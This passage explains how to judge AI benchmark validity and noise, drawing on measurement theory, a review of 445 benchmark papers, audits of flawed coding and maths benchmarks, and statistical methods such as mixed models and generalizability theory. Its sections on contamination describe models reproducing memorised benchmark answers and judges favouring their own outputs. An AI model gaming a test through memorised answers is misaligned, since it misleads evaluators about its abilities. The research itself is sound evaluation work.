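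Real tests often did badly when Campbell and Fiske looked at them this way. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had apparently formed a general impression of each child and rated everything accordingly. Three parts of another test, meant to measure "social intelligence", correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but 0.29 to 0.48 with tests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

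"Mathematical reasoning" in AI could turn out the same way, partly because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If scores on two tests each correlate 0.8 with model size, they will correlate 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with each other even if the tests have nothing else in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract statistically from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. A high correlation between T and another mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluators have controlled for model size.

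### Seven lenses

Jacobs and Wallach brought seven kinds of validity from the social sciences into computing: face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity. Wallach and colleagues describe kinds of validity like these as lenses through which to question a measurement.

Face validity is the degree to which a measure looks plausible. T has face validity because word problems look like a test of mathematical reasoning. Looking plausible is a useful first check but not much more. The psychologist Charles Mosier, whom Salaudeen and colleagues quote, called face validity "gratifying to the ego of the unwary test constructor" because it seems to make further checking unnecessary.

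Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the construct as its users have defined it. T contains no proofs and no geometry that depends on a diagram, which is a serious gap if the definition of mathematical reasoning includes them. Experts usually judge this. Charles Lawshe suggested a way to summarise their opinions of each item:

content validity ratio = (number who call the item essential − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

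If eight out of ten mathematicians call an item essential, its content validity ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.6. An item that only half of them call essential gets 0.

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict a relevant outcome outside the test. For example, if T has predictive validity, models with higher scores on it should make fewer mistakes when they check engineers' calculations next year. One model's score can't show this, so researchers have to follow several models with a wide range of scores. If all the models score between 88% and 92%, the correlation between scores and mistakes will probably be weak even if T is a good test.

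Hypothesis validity is how well the scores support a hypothesis about the construct that people have independent reasons to believe. Most people would expect a model to reason better when it can write out its working than when it must answer at once. Equal T scores in both conditions would be a reason to doubt T (or the hypothesis). Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the boundary between hypothesis validity and predictive validity isn't always clear. Assessing either one means testing links in Cronbach and Meehl's network.

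Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If T became famous, developers might train their models on word problems and neglect proofs. A school might read "reasons well about mathematics" in an advertisement and let the model teach without supervision.

### From kinds of validity to one argument

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, argued against treating these lenses as separate kinds of validity, which a developer could check off one by one. He saw validity as one overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the ways they use them, and he put every kind of evidence under construct validity. On his account, a test goes wrong mainly by leaving out part of the construct, as T does with proofs, or by producing scores that depend on things outside it, such as leaked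 answers.

Messick included consequences in the evidence about validity, but he did not count every bad outcome against a test. If a school buys the model because of its score on T and the model then teaches proofs badly, the harm comes from the gap in T and counts against T's validity. If the model teaches well and a human tutor loses work, that harm doesn't show that the score was misleading.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, adopt much of this view. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, describes them as among the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences. The *Standards* list five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Internal structure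 is how the items relate to one another. If T is supposed to measure one ability, models that do well on some of its items should tend to do well on the rest.

Response processes are the ways test-takers arrive at their answers. Cronbach and Meehl already recommended watching students work, because a low mathematics score means something different if the students misread the questions. Evaluators can read a model's written working, although it may not faithfully record how the model got the answer. Some now have another model read it. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) sets out to validate an instrument of this kind, in which an assessor model rates a system on nine cognitive dimensions and supplies six judgements, excerpts, its reasoning and a confidence score for each. Evaluators then also need evidence that the assessor measures what it is meant to measure.

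Messick's approach leaves test makers with a practical difficulty, because they could go on gathering evidence forever. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed that they first write down every inference between the test-taker's answers and the intended use of the score, and then check the doubtful ones. For T, the developer has to infer that:

- the program marked the 200 answers correctly, so 90% is the right score;
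- the model would score about 90% on other problems of the same kind;
- success on such problems reflects mathematical reasoning more broadly;
- a model that reasons this well is good enough for a particular job, such as tutoring.

A leaked answer key undermines the second inference and the absence of proofs undermines the third, but checking the marks can't fix either problem. The fourth inference also requires deciding what level of performance is good enough. Under Kane's approach, a developer who claims less has less to defend. For example, claiming only that the model can solve problems like those in T requires just the first two inferences.

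### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think the validity literature has made the concept too complicated. They say a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. In their view, validity is a property of the test and does not depend on how anyone uses the scores.

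Their emphasis on cause addresses a weakness in arguments from correlation. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Height would also correlate with reading ability and years of schooling, much as a vocabulary test would, but it doesn't measure vocabulary. Similarly, scores on two benchmarks could correlate because both rise with model size, which could mislead evaluators into thinking the benchmarks measure the same ability.

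The disagreement matters for AI because it is unclear whether "reasoning" names one attribute. One model might get 90% on T through a mixture of remembered solutions, reliable arithmetic and multi-step planning, and another might get 90% with a different mixture. If models have no single ability to reason, then T can't be a valid measure of it under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, however well T predicts other things. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) distinguishes this problem from a milder one, in which a trait clearly exists but may not be what causes the differences in scores. Under Messick's and Kane's views, the developer could still defend a more limited interpretation of the score, such as "likely to be accurate on school algebra".

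Salaudeen and colleagues reject Borsboom's definition because it leaves out the decisions people make with scores. This is a fair objection when a hospital or school is choosing a system, since even a valid test can be the wrong basis for the choice. But the developer in the example made a claim about the model itself, that it reasons well. Borsboom and colleagues are right that correlations alone can't establish this. Researchers would also need some account of how reasoning produces right answers, and experiments that change the supposed ability and test whether the scores change too.

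Researchers may not need a theory of an ability before they start measuring it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged heat by touch, then found that mercury gave more regular results, and only later explained why with a theory of moving particles. By then, people already trusted the thermometer over touch. Research on "reasoning" could follow the same path, or it could split the idea into several abilities.

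Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers carry out the construct validation programme Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI evaluators would be borrowing a demanding standard that psychologists themselves often ignore. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that they have so far paid construct validity little attention.

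### How the evidence grows with the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* is an attempt to make the standard manageable for AI. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and Salaudeen and colleagues build on this by starting from the claim. They ask whether the claim is about a construct or about a criterion, which is something evaluators can measure directly. They then ask whether the evaluators measured what the claim is about or something else, and whether the argument from the measurement to the claim has to rely on a construct.

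One paper groups the evidence into five kinds: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Criterion validity covers agreement with an established measure as well as prediction. External validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings. The paper's main example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. It considers progressively broader claims, using only the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

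The narrowest claim is that a system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. Supporting it mainly requires evidence of content and external validity. Experts wrote the questions and did better on them than non-experts, which is a good sign, but the questions may miss some topics, and nobody had compared the results with those from other science tests.

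A claim that a system can answer scientific questions in general also needs evidence of criterion validity. Evaluators could compare GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams, or check whether the scores predict how systems perform later. The GPQA paper did not test any such predictions.

A stronger claim is that a high GPQA score means a system can diagnose patients accurately. Without direct evidence that GPQA scores predict diagnostic accuracy, this claim depends on inferences from GPQA scores to scientific reasoning, from scientific reasoning to medical reasoning, and from medical reasoning to diagnosis. Each inference needs support, and a system could reason well in one field and poorly in another.

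Salaudeen and colleagues want all five kinds of evidence for the broadest claim, that the system has a general ability to reason. Nobody had checked whether GPQA scores agreed with other tests of reasoning, or whether they mostly reflected knowledge and memory. GPQA's developers had tested people who could use Google, which helps to separate reasoning from looking things up, but time limits may have made the questions harder for people for reasons unrelated to reasoning ability. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a 2024 announcement in which Anthropic interpreted GPQA this broadly, presenting it as a measure of its model's "graduate-level reasoning".

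Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and work towards an instrument, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues also allow evaluators to start with an existing score and work out which claims it can support. If olympiad results reliably predicted success on linear algebra exams, Salaudeen and colleagues would accept the prediction even while people argued about what the olympiad measures. They follow Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected to Messick treating all validity as construct validity. This approach is practical because many benchmarks already exist and few people can build a new one for every claim.

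However, Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the evidence for each claim, as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, are subjective. They also leave it to others to build a nomological network for AI, although their broader claims depend on one. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about T and still disagree about whether it shows that a model reasons well.

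## How well do current AI benchmarks meet that standard?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. The experts recorded how each paper defined, tested and justified what it claimed to measure. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. These weaknesses matter because anyone judging whether a benchmark score supports a claim depends largely on what the benchmark's makers did and reported.

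### How the review worked

The team started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to screen out papers that did not seem to create a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522, and human reviewers rejected another 77. To check the screening, the reviewers also sorted 50 papers by hand. Of those 50, the screening had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and two that didn't.

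Each reviewer worked through a codebook, a fixed list of questions about the paper. For 46 papers two reviewers did this independently, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale called the Brennan–Prediger kappa. On this scale 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no question the formula is simple:

kappa = 2 × share of papers on which the reviewers agree − 1

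Agreement varied widely around the average. Reviewers nearly always agreed about whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.94) and whether its tasks looked like a plausible test (0.93). They barely agreed about whether a paper defined what it measured (0.07), how its makers had sampled the items (0.12), or how closely the tasks resembled real use (0.15). Reviewers agreed on whether a paper contained a definition for 54% of papers, while two people who ignored the papers and each answered yes 78% of the time would agree on about 66%. The double-checked sample is small, but the percentages for these low-agreement questions are clearly rough. Bean and colleagues call the overall consistency moderate, which is fair for the codebook as a whole but too generous for some of its most quotable results.

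### What the reviewers found

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For example, benchmarks of AI "alignment" often target qualities such as harmlessness, which people define in many ways. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Another 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Designers reused data from older benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and used only datasets that were easy to get in 12.3%. Relying on available data can skew a test in ways its makers don't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators.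 Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a small gap between two models is due to chance.

Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers set a low bar for this, and designers could meet it by suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those from similar benchmarks. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the counts in their appendix show that the reviewers already considered most of these benchmarks realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic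 setting. An example would be comparing a model's marks on medical exam questions with its help to doctors in practice, which is probably the evidence a hospital choosing a system would want most.

A result more favourable to benchmark designers is that the reviewers judged 435 papers to have kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions, and only 18 to have gone beyond it. Here the reviewers agreed well with each other (0.85). If researchers seldom overclaim in their papers, much of the exaggeration probably comes later, when other people quote the scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that companies now establish and compare what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts, which highlight selected benchmarks.

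The review by Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stopped at 2024. They also acknowledge that the automated screening may have missed some papers and that most papers had only one main reviewer.

### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and tried them out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

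| Recommendation | Applied to GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | The paper describes both the ability and the task, but should separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning. |
| Measure only that | Slips in arithmetic also cost marks. The test could accept an expression such as 36 − 22 and compute the result itself. |
| Choose items that represent the whole task | The writers received varied prompts, which helps. Reworded questions would show whether phrasing affects the results. |
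| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | This does not apply, because people wrote the problems from scratch. |
| Prepare for contamination | The test needs some secret items and a canary string, a marker that helps developers keep the test out of training data. |
| Compare models with statistics | The sample is large, and the paper reports standard deviations over several runs. |
| Analyse the errors | The paper has no error analysis. Other researchers later sorted the mistakes into types, which helped them improve models. |
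| Justify the claim of validity | The paper explains how its problems improve on older sets, but not how they relate to logical reasoning in general. |

One paper concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that the benchmark's makers needed to be clearer when they moved from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The paper does not expect every benchmark to satisfy its whole checklist, but it asks designers to publish their answers and explain whatever they skipped.

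Their advice on contamination covers more than leaked questions. A model can also benefit from having seen part of an answer or a closely related text. Even without a leak, researchers who want to do well on a popular benchmark keep the training methods that raise their scores, so over the years those methods come to suit that particular test.

The advice is sensible, but it is based on expert judgement and on what benchmark papers contain. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow it predict real performance any better.

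### Faulty items in three well-known benchmarks

A paper can follow every recommendation on that list and still describe a test full of mistakes. Audits of three prominent benchmarks in 2026 found faults in a large share of the items.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code from that time, then writes a change. A program then runs tests the model has not seen, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experienced engineers examined 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those they considered unfair.

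*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description left out. For example, one test looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

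The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to have faults of this kind. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass any of those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which would leave a better programmer little room to score higher.

Models could still score higher by having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a specific parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the correct detail that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns trying to get the answers out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes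 or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples of this contamination but no overall rate, so its effect on scores is hard to estimate.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers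 per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because the engineers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged.

Some strict tests lowered scores by rejecting good solutions, as before, but other tests raised scores because they checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. A model that solved all 482 tasks the engineers had not faulted, and no others, would score 66%. The leading score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 105 passes on tasks the engineers considered broken. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its models, although in this case it was also retracting its own recommendation.

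FrontierMath shows that careful authorship doesn't prevent such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. On May 11 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. When Epoch AI released the corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, on June 12, the share found to have errors had risen to 42%. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch AI discloses.

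The corrections raised all models' scores but left their order broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The old version was therefore probably good enough for picking the strongest model, but its scores understated the share of such problems that a model could solve.

### When rankings hold up and scores do not

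Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, uses this difference to defend benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus writes that Hardt, the author of a new book on benchmarks, considers them broken but fixable. Hardt set out his argument in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts the usual complaints, including that researchers game benchmarks and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. Researchers also broke the statistical rule that a test set should stay locked away, by putting test sets on the internet and competing on them for years. Yet the field made enormous progress this way. Hardt argues that this happened because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset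 to another even though their scores do not.

His best evidence comes from image recognition, where ImageNet was the main benchmark of the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but gains on the old test corresponded to larger gains on the new one.

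*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) went further, using a dataset made to be deliberately unlike ImageNet. It has the same 1,000 categories of 1,000 images, but the categories are different and arbitrary, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six neural network designs from scratch on the new images, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The best reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but all six ranked in the same order on both datasets. This is a hard test of whether rankings carry over to new data, but the designs span a decade of progress, and close rivals are harder to rank. On a third dataset, the uncertainty ranges of the two newest designs overlapped.

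Salaudeen and Hardt explain why they trust order more than accuracy with a thought experiment. Take two copies of a benchmark and put random labels on a different share of the items in each. The scores will differ, but the copies still measure the same thing. The arithmetic for faulty items in general is:

observed score = share of sound items × score on sound items + share of faulty items × score on faulty items

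Errors that affect all models alike don't change how a benchmark ranks them, but contamination can. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's items are faulty, model A solves 70% of the sound items and model B solves 74%. If both fail every faulty item, A scores 58.8% and B scores 62.2%, so B still ranks higher. But if A has seen the answers during training and passes half of the faulty items, it scores 66.8% and ranks above B.

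Hardt recognises this problem: an outsider cannot know what a language model has already seen, and a worse model may score higher simply because it "crammed better for the test". He also warns that many benchmarks now combine results from dozens of tasks into one ranking, much as an election combines votes, and that adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. Rankings are also threatened when language models serve as judges, because they tend to favour their own answers. When the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of correct answers collected from people.

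His remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model briefly on a benchmark's practice items before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 open models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. With the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, or agreement on roughly three model pairs in four. After this training, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on nearly nine pairs in ten, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

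This result is most useful to an engineer who plans to adapt an open model to a particular job, because it compares models after that kind of adaptation. It can also help researchers decide which starting model has more potential. It is less useful to a school that will use a chatbot as sold, since any preparation by the developer is part of the product. The figure of 0.52 is more relevant to that school, and it is a reason to test candidate chatbots on the school's own tasks. The experiment also included no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't retrain the largest commercial models in this way.

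Hardt's argument gives much less support to claims about an ability. A ranking shows which model did best, but the best model may still be bad at the task. The agreement between rankings is also too general to show that a test measures the ability it is named after. After the extra training, benchmarks from different subjects agreed with one another almost as well as benchmarks from the same subject, so a ranking on medical questions predicted a ranking on mathematics. Campbell and Fiske would call this convergent evidence without discriminant evidence. A single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and it closely followed the amount of computing that developers had used to train each model. Someone choosing between models can use that regularity without knowing its cause, but it gives little support to a developer's claim that a model reasons well about mathematics.

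## How much of a benchmark score is noise?

A model that scores 72% on a benchmark is not necessarily better than one that scores 70%. Their ranking might have reversed if the benchmark's makers had written different questions, or if someone had run the same test again. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. If another model marks the answers, the score also depends on which model does the marking.

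*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites one study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points, and another in which the standard deviation between runs reached nine points even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Yet Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers compare models without any uncertainty estimate.

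### Standard errors and clusters

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each and gets 70% right. If the questions are a random sample of those it could have faced, and its success on one is independent of its success on the others, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points

The standard error is roughly how far a score like this typically falls from the average score over infinitely many new samples of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, in each direction, so here it runs from 66% to 74%.

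Questions often come in groups, such as five questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. Suppose the 500 questions form 100 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = √3, to 3.55 points, and the interval widens to about ±7. The 500 questions carry only as much information as 167 independent ones.

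Comparing two models on the same questions measures the difference between them more precisely. Suppose a second model gets 74% on the ungrouped version of the test. If the two models had answered different sets of 500 questions, the interval around the 4-point gap would be about ±5.6 points, so the gap could easily be luck. If they answered the same 500 questions, and the second model alone got 40 right while the first alone got 20 right, only those 60 questions affect the difference, and the interval shrinks to about ±3 points.

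Luck also inflates scores when developers publish only their best result. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, and published only the top score. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. On the 500-question test, luck would add about 4 points.

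Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 manuscript from Anthropic, urged AI evaluators to report standard errors and to test whether differences between models could be due to chance. Its formulas assume large samples. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk, calls the manuscript "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because statisticians have had more general models for about half a century.

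### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The ±4-point interval is for the model's expected score on questions like those in the test. Its expected score on those exact 500 questions is a different quantity, and evaluators often don't say which one they mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

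Repeating the test shows why the distinction matters. A model's results vary partly because it finds some questions harder than others and partly because it is inconsistent on the same question. At 70% accuracy, the total variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose 0.15 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.06 from inconsistency. With N questions and R runs, the squared standard errors are:

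benchmark accuracy: 0.06 ÷ (N × R)

generalized accuracy: (0.15 + 0.06 ÷ R) ÷ N

One run of the 500 questions gives an interval of about ±2.1 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.0 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs narrow these to ±0.7 and ±3.5. Extra runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy arbitrarily precise, but the interval for generalized accuracy soon stops narrowing unless the evaluators add questions. A developer checking whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set of tasks needs benchmark accuracy. Someone who says a model is good at science needs at least generalized accuracy, because that claim covers questions outside the test.

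NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Leaderboards sometimes hide this. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents 89 tasks at a computer's command line, bases its published intervals on repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses and found that the published intervals didn't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. A company that has already chosen one harness can ignore variation between harnesses, but a claim about the models in general must account for it. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if scaffolds, or harnesses, contribute to the variance, an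 estimate of a model's ability partly reflects the scaffold.

### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a way of estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In general form, such a model predicts the probability p that a system answers a question correctly:

logit(p) = overall level + system effect + question effect + system–question interaction

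Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. If the overall level is 0.85 and the other effects are zero, p is 70%. For a question one unit harder, p falls to 46%.

The model is "mixed" because it treats some effects as fixed and others as random. Evaluators usually care about the particular systems they tested, so the system effects are fixed. The questions stand in for a larger population, so the model treats their effects as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same approach in defence testing, where it accounts for good and bad days and lets testers generalise beyond the days they observed.

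Keller and colleagues tried GLMMs on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy close to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because GLMMs make more assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

The GLMMs also showed things that averages hide. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistency on the same question. Running the logic problems several times would therefore help more than rerunning the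 table problems. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were hardest for the models, and the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned had only a weak relationship with difficulty for the models. (Estimating the difficulty of questions together with the ability of test-takers is also the basis of item response theory, a family of models from educational testing.)

Generalized accuracy depends on a partly imaginary population of questions. Experts wrote GPQA's questions under particular instructions rather than drawing them at random from a list of all graduate-level science questions. The population consists of whatever else similar experts might have written under the same instructions. A narrow interval for generalized accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a university's real exams.

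### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses the same family of models in a software package named HiBayES. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it partly for tests with little data, because one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They object that Miller's methods need roughly 20 to 30 results per group to be trustworthy.

Evaluation data come in layers. Each question may be run several times, a benchmark contains many questions, and a domain such as coding contains several benchmarks. The HiBayES software can estimate several layers together. If one benchmark has few results, its estimate is based partly on results from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The method is Bayesian, so the evaluator first states a range of plausible values, called a prior, and the software updates it with the data.

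In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. An average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance at about 66%, which gives the two domains equal weight, with an interval that covered both domain scores. Averaging the two scores also gives about 66%, so the main advantage of HiBayES here is an interval that reflects how much the domains differ.

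The prior needs as much scrutiny as the data. In this example, it assumes that domains typically differ by only a few percentage points. Thousands of items easily outweighed that assumption, but ten runs of an expensive task might not have. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether a prior implies sensible results, and they argue that a prior at least makes the assumptions visible to critics.

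One of their rules is harder to defend. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model has an interval of 66% to 74% from 500 questions, and another has an interval of 40% to 90% from ten. Under this rule, the models would count as equivalent, although the evaluators know almost nothing about the second one. A better test of equivalence is whether the interval for the difference between the two models' scores is narrow and close to zero.

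### Dividing the error among its sources

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more questions, more runs and more judges. Generalizability theory helps with this choice. Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan covered it in a 2001 textbook. The theory replaces the single error term in classical test theory with a separate term for each source of error. A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes, and a decision study then predicts how precise the scores would be under other designs.

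In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two people and seven AI raters scored the writing of 30 test-takers. The analysis divided the variation in scores into seven parts. Three came from differences among test-takers, tasks and raters, and three from pairings of these, such as a rater scoring one writer unusually generously. The seventh combined the interaction of all three with whatever variation remained unexplained.

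For AI benchmarks, a system takes the place of the test-taker. When evaluators compare systems on the same items with the same judges, the error variance is:

error variance = SI ÷ items + SJ ÷ judges + R ÷ (items × judges)

SI is the variance from particular systems doing unusually well on particular items, SJ is the variance from particular judges favouring particular systems, and R is the remaining variance. The reliability of the comparison is S ÷ (S + error variance), where S is the variance from real differences between systems. This table uses invented values of S = 0.10, SI = 0.60, SJ = 0.04 and R = 0.90.

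| Items | Judges | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.040 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.034 | 0.75 |

Five judges marking 30 items each do better than one judge marking 300, with half as many judgements. They even do better than one judge marking an unlimited number of items, because extra items don't reduce the error from that judge's preference for certain systems.

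Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling with about 350,000 judgements in which AI judges marked answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single judge from a varied panel of nine could not exceed 0.60. Restricting the panel to six current models raised the ceiling to 0.798. The other three sets of items also had a ceiling, but for a single judge from the six it was above 0.8, the conventional threshold.

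Reliability also depends on what evaluators ask the judges to do. When Anand replaced a generic set of instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1–10 scale and include model answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the reliability ceiling to 0.986, although this experiment included only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first. The median improvement in the published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so a team that shows its own system first could get a typical improvement from answer order alone. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of this bias.

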